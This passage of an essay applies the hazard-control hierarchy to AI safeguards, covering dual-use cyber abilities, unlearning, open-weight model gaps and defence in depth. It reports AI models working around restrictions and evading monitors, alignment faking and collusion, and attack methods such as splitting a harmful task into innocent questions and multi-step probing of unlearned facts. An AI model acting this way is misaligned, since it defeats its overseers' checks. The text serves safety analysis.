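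A false assumption behind the comparison undermines the ranking if a lower-ranked safeguard would leave people safer than eliminating the hazard, even when elimination is possible. It changes how AI safeguards map onto the hierarchy if a safeguard belongs at another level, or if someone other than the developer has to apply it. Otherwise, it only makes elimination harder. The hierarchy already allows for this, since an employer may move down when a level isn't feasible.

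### When the dangerous ability is the product

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that strong coding ability can help attackers as well as ordinary programmers. In cybersecurity, legitimate use and attack are nearly the same task. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model for security teams that the company trained to find exploitable flaws, confirm them and develop fixes. OpenAI could not remove the ability to find such flaws and still have a product.

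Defenders would lose out as well. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the selected partners given Claude Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

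Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a month nicknamed "Black October" for its wave of critical disclosures. The people who respond to cyberattacks were strained, which Lambert takes as a sign that the system is working. He expects the rise in disclosed flaws to take a long time to level off. Until then, attackers can exploit any published flaw that remains unpatched.

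One reply is to remove hazardous knowledge from the public model but let authorised users keep its benefits. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does this by concentrating the knowledge in removable parts of the model, much as GRAM does with its modules. During the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, related text still goes to those parts, so the knowledge doesn't spread back into the rest. The developer then deletes those parts from the public version and keeps the full model for authorised users. Shilov and colleagues also propose making two versions from one training run.

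This reply is more convincing for biology than for programming. Someone who wants help with a contract loses nothing if the model is poor at virology. But a model has to recognise insecure code to write secure code, so the public version would probably be worse at programming.

### Explosives makers and hospitals

Some workplaces can't remove a hazard because it is part of the work. Feakins and colleagues give the example of nuclear power, where some risk of a radiological spill is inherent in running a plant. Such workplaces still use the hierarchy by removing the part of the hazard that the work doesn't need.

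Explosives makers have done this since the 1860s. Miners wanted the power of nitroglycerine, but the liquid could explode if someone dropped it. Alfred Nobel soaked it into a porous earth to make dynamite, which still broke rock but was much less sensitive to shock. Modern suppliers can go further by pumping the ingredients into the borehole separately or as an insensitive mixture, so that they become a working explosive only there.

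Hospitals need potassium chloride to treat patients whose potassium is too low, but injecting it undiluted can stop the heart. Many hospitals have therefore removed the concentrated vials from ordinary wards and supply diluted bags instead. Patients can still get the treatment, but nurses on those wards can no longer pick up a concentrated vial by mistake.

| | Explosives maker | Hospital | AI developer |
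|---|---|---|---|
| What has to stay | The power to break rock | Potassium as a treatment | The ability to find software flaws |
| What can go | Sensitivity to shock | Concentrated vials on ordinary wards | The most advanced form of the ability in the public version |
| Who bears the remaining risk | Workers and neighbours | Patients, who also benefit | Often people who never use the model |

The comparison weakens the excuse that customers want the ability, because that excuse doesn't explain why every customer needs all of it. But the comparison is limited because an AI developer knows little about most of its users, whereas explosives makers sell to licensed buyers and hospitals know their patients. Hospitals can also usually weigh the risk and benefit to a single patient, whereas in AI misuse the person harmed is a stranger to the one who got the answer.

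When an AI ability is dual-use, eliminating it also eliminates its beneficial uses, and sometimes that loss is so large that elimination isn't feasible. Dual use alone doesn't make a barrier safer than removal, but a barrier can be safer when attackers can get the same ability from someone else, because removal then takes it away only from defenders.

### Dangerous abilities from harmless knowledge

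An employer can trace a solvent to a labelled drum, but a model's dangerous ability may have no single source. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* reports that it is still unclear how particular features of the training data lead to new capabilities.

Sometimes the source exists but is hard to find. Rathi and Radford recall that early language models sometimes learned things that seemed to be missing from their training data, and that unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents. Better filters can help find such text.

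Other cases involve knowledge that a developer thought it had removed. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three language models and found that supposedly forgotten facts could still be reached through other chains of reasoning. For example, a model that no longer says who wrote a novel might still give the name when asked who won a prize that year and what else the winner wrote. Multi-step questions sometimes recovered the knowledge better than direct ones. The facts had stayed in the model, which is more evidence that such unlearning is a barrier.

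A deeper problem is that harmless parts can be combined into a harmful ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes attackers who break a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. A car thief might ask in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch and in another which wires have to touch. Both answers are useful to a mechanic. To prevent this by filtering the training data, a developer would have to remove car repair from it.

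Some workplace hazards also come from combinations. Bleach and ammonia are both ordinary cleaning products, but they give off toxic gas when mixed. An employer can treat the combination as the hazard and keep the two apart, or stop buying one of them. Pieces of knowledge are harder to keep apart, because a capable model can combine them in its own reasoning, and a user can combine answers from several conversations or several companies' models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a model can also pick up a missing capability through online search.

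Some dangerous knowledge still has to come from difficult laboratory experiments, because nobody can confidently deduce their results from general biology. If an ability depends on such results, a developer can look for their source.

If a model can use harmless knowledge to work out what was filtered out of its training data, filtering that data is no longer elimination but an engineering control that slows an attacker down. A safeguard can move down a level without anyone changing it, because the next model reasons better. A workshop without solvent stays that way until somebody brings some in, but a developer that has eliminated a capability from one model has to test for it again in the next.

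### Attackers and models that respond to barriers

People who attack AI systems change their methods when a barrier stops them, which Bengio and colleagues call a "cat and mouse" game. Developers need examples of a failure before they can train a model against it, so attackers look for failures developers haven't seen. Among major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompt injection attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell but remained relatively high.

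Monitoring has a similar problem. Ziosi and colleagues argue that monitoring signals become harder to keep up to date as users and models change in response to each other. An employer can use a machine guard's past failures to estimate how often it will fail next year, but the same estimate is much less reliable for a classifier, because next year's attackers will have studied the classifier.

Models may adapt as well. Claude models have worked around restrictions to finish a task, and GPT-6 Astra could evade its monitors when testers told it to. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, discuss two possibilities that are more worrying. A model might pretend during training to share its developers' goals and act differently later, or several AI systems might collude so that one doesn't report another. Dung and Mai describe the evidence for such pretence as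 tentative, and collusion as a hypothesis.

Workers bypass controls too, which is one reason the hierarchy favours controls that are hard to defeat. This preference matters more when there are attackers, because getting past a classifier doesn't give them knowledge that data filtering kept out of the model. According to the Singapore Consensus, careful filtering of training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model after release.

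For dangerous knowledge, adaptation strengthens the case for the hierarchy's ordering. It also favours fixed limits over classifiers, because an agent can't get past a missing network connection by finding the right words, as it might with a classifier.

For dangerous behaviour, adaptation changes the mapping, since behavioural training can't count as elimination on the strength of tests that the model may recognise.

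### What other developers supply

Five months after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was also strong at building complete software attacks without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

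Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones:

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research group | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Cybersecurity, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model | 6 to 7 months |
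| Singapore Consensus | Common benchmarks, varying by capability | 3 to 12 months |

These are gaps in test scores, and an open-weight model could match a closed one on a benchmark but be less useful for a real attack. Still, they suggest that a company acting alone can keep a capability from the public for months rather than years. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can remove a model, which deters many casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can still share it.

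The supply objection applies mainly to misuse. If a company disconnects its agents from live websites, those agents can't submit a false police report, whatever other companies' agents do. If it stops offering companion chat to children, it removes the harm its own product would have caused, although some children may move to a competitor. But someone planning an attack needs only one supplier, so potential victims remain exposed as long as any company offers a model that can help.

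Workplace hazards can also be shared in this way. A firm that gave up 1,1,1-trichloroethane protected its own workers from the vapour immediately, but it could not save the ozone layer while other firms kept using the solvent. Elimination was still the right goal, but governments had to achieve it together through an international agreement, the Montreal Protocol. The supply objection likewise changes who has to apply the top level of the hierarchy to AI misuse.

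One developer's restraint can still be useful, because a delay gives defenders time. The partners who found those 10,000 vulnerabilities had a head start of about five months. Its value depends on how many flaws people then fixed. A leading developer may also be the only supplier of a new ability for a while, and rivals who train on its model's answers can't copy an ability the model lacks.

Developers can misuse the argument that a capability is already available elsewhere. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* compared deliberately retrained versions of gpt-oss with existing open and closed models. The retrained versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the company's "High" threshold for biology. This is a reasonable way to estimate a release's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do. But Bengio and colleagues warn that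 small increases add up. If ten successive releases each raise a risk by 7%, they nearly double it (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97), even though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small.

In cybersecurity, the hierarchy's order can be wrong for a single developer when an ability is dual-use and available elsewhere. Once attackers can download a model that finds software flaws, a company that removes this ability from its own model barely slows them down and deprives defenders of a tool. Vetted access would then leave people safer than elimination, although it ranks lower in the hierarchy. The case for withholding the ability is much stronger before attackers have such a model, so the right level of control for the same ability can change within a few months.

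This reasoning is weaker for biological weapons. A software company can repair a flaw in days and send the fix to every customer, but developing a vaccine and vaccinating a whole population takes much longer. The help a model gives defenders is therefore less likely to offset the help it gives biological attackers, so the case for removing its ability to help attackers is stronger, even when other suppliers exist.

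### Several layers instead of a ranking

In defence in depth, a developer uses several imperfect safeguards and relies on them not to fail together, instead of looking for the best one. Dung and Mai illustrate the appeal with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion cases, but if the techniques always fail together, the chance is still 10%, the same as with one technique.

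Real safeguards fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose two safeguards each fail with probability *p*, and a share *s* of each one's failures have a common cause that defeats both. The probability that both fail is then roughly:

*s* × *p* + ((1 − *s*) × *p*)²

If two safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing (*p* = 10%) and share no failures, the chance that both fail is 1%. If 30% of failures are shared, the chance rises to 3% + 0.49%, or about 3.5%. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness lowers it only to about 3.0%, because the shared 3% remains however many such layers the developer adds. Reducing shared failures from 30% to 10% would lower it much more, to about 1.8% with just two safeguards.

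Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI systems against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to be aligned. Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model all fit easily into current training methods, but they were vulnerable to almost all the same conditions. A developer that combined all three would therefore have fewer independent layers of protection than it seemed.

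Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, complemented each other much better. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai, the pair would cover nearly every condition except dangerous generalisation from training, if developers can make the two work together. They call their analysis exploratory. It rests on argument rather than measured failure rates, so it is more useful for identifying likely overlaps than for estimating risk.

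The paper's results also give some support to the hierarchy. Scientist AI, the proposed substitute for agents, had among the fewest weaknesses because it is meant to remove the source of misalignment instead of correcting it afterwards. Its main weakness was the safety tax, the performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. The paper's extreme example is a rule that limits everyone to building AI as weak as that of 2010, which would be safe but ignored by many developers. Safeguards near the top of the hierarchy tend to fail because developers don't adopt them, while those lower down tend to fail because they don't work well enough.

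Repeated attempts make a barrier more likely to fail than its error rate suggests. If a barrier lets through 0.1% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Repeated attempts don't have the same effect when a capability has been removed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a filter left enough knowledge in the model to be useful to an attacker. The chance of a successful attack on the unguarded model is then 10% whether the attacker tries once or 1,000 times, because every attempt depends on whether that knowledge is there.

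| Attempts | Barrier alone | Removal alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 6.3% |

In this invented example, the barrier is a hundred times better than removal against a single attempt but worse after about 105 attempts. Using both is better than using either alone, however many attempts there are, provided the two fail independently. In practice, attempts are rarely independent of one another. Repeating the same blocked question may never work, and a skilled attacker learns from each refusal and improves.

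The table also shows how valuable a low-ranked safeguard can be. If staff ban an attacker after ten attempts, the barrier's chance of failing falls from 63% to 1%, as long as the attacker can't open new accounts. Without the ban, a developer would need a classifier about a hundred times more accurate to get the same result.

Defence in depth conflicts with the ranking only when a developer uses it as a reason not to consider elimination. Safeguards from different levels of the hierarchy are more likely to fail for different reasons. A new phrasing that gets past one classifier may well get past another trained on the same examples, but it can't give a model knowledge it lacks or open a closed network connection. The Singapore Consensus applies the same logic outside the model by making societal resilience a separate priority, because prevention alone has proved insufficient.

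### Does high-reliability engineering transfer to advanced AI?

A broader objection is that the engineering tradition behind the hierarchy depends on understanding the thing being built. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes (2026) considers whether that tradition can work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of work people do. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used to be a physicist at a firm whose engineers built missile guidance systems and a spacecraft instrument. He was responding to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticised AI safety researchers for rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields and urged them to write detailed specifications.

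According to Byrnes, engineers who build something that has to work the first time know exactly what it should do and in which conditions. They have a model of how it works that predicts its performance from the properties of its parts. They then run tests that produce many measurements, not just a pass or a fail, and compare these with the predictions to find what the model left out. Careful assembly, inspection and investigation of near misses support this work.

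Byrnes thinks in one sense these methods obviously do not transfer. Suppose someone asks an AGI to found and run a company as successful as Amazon. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running its later cloud computing business, because that kind of business didn't exist. The AGI would be valuable because it could do things its developers hadn't thought of, so they couldn't specify the right action for every situation.

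In another sense, Byrnes thinks the methods have to transfer. Developers can test an AGI safely in some ways, but such systems have to behave well the first time they have a real chance to take power irreversibly, because developers won't get a second try. He calls the engineering practices the "bare minimum" for getting a new system right the first time. A specification would presumably have to describe the AGI's motives rather than its actions, and Byrnes says he doesn't know how to write or verify one.

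One response is to specify only what the AGI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that a capable system that follows only the letter of a list will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the system reliably follows the spirit, a single instruction not to do bad things would be enough. Developers don't yet know how to guarantee that a system will follow either the letter or the spirit of its instructions.

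Another response is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can learn from harmless mistakes. Byrnes objects that the conditions in which AGI would matter most differ too much from any safe test. A commenter suggests aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, as vehicle engineers make cars safer without solving every traffic problem. Byrnes compares this with testing a car at low speed on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain, where it may fail completely even if it worked 99.99% of the time on the track.

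Another commenter points out that a data centre would contain many AI systems, so developers could use redundancy to build a reliable whole from unreliable parts. This is defence in depth again, and it depends on the systems not sharing weaknesses, but copies of one model share nearly all of theirs.

Byrnes's objection is strong against claims that training has eliminated bad motives, but much weaker for the other hazards considered here. A developer can specify exactly which servers an agent may contact, and can check the setting without understanding the agent's reasoning. Applying the hierarchy also requires less than high-reliability engineering does, because a developer can remove an agent's access to a payment system without predicting everything the agent might do with it.

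This advantage mostly disappears with Byrnes's company-founding AGI. Its owner would want it to have money, staff and freedom to act in ways nobody had planned, so each limit would remove part of what the owner wanted. If its developers can't show that its motives are safe, the options left at the top of the hierarchy are to build a less autonomous system or to wait.
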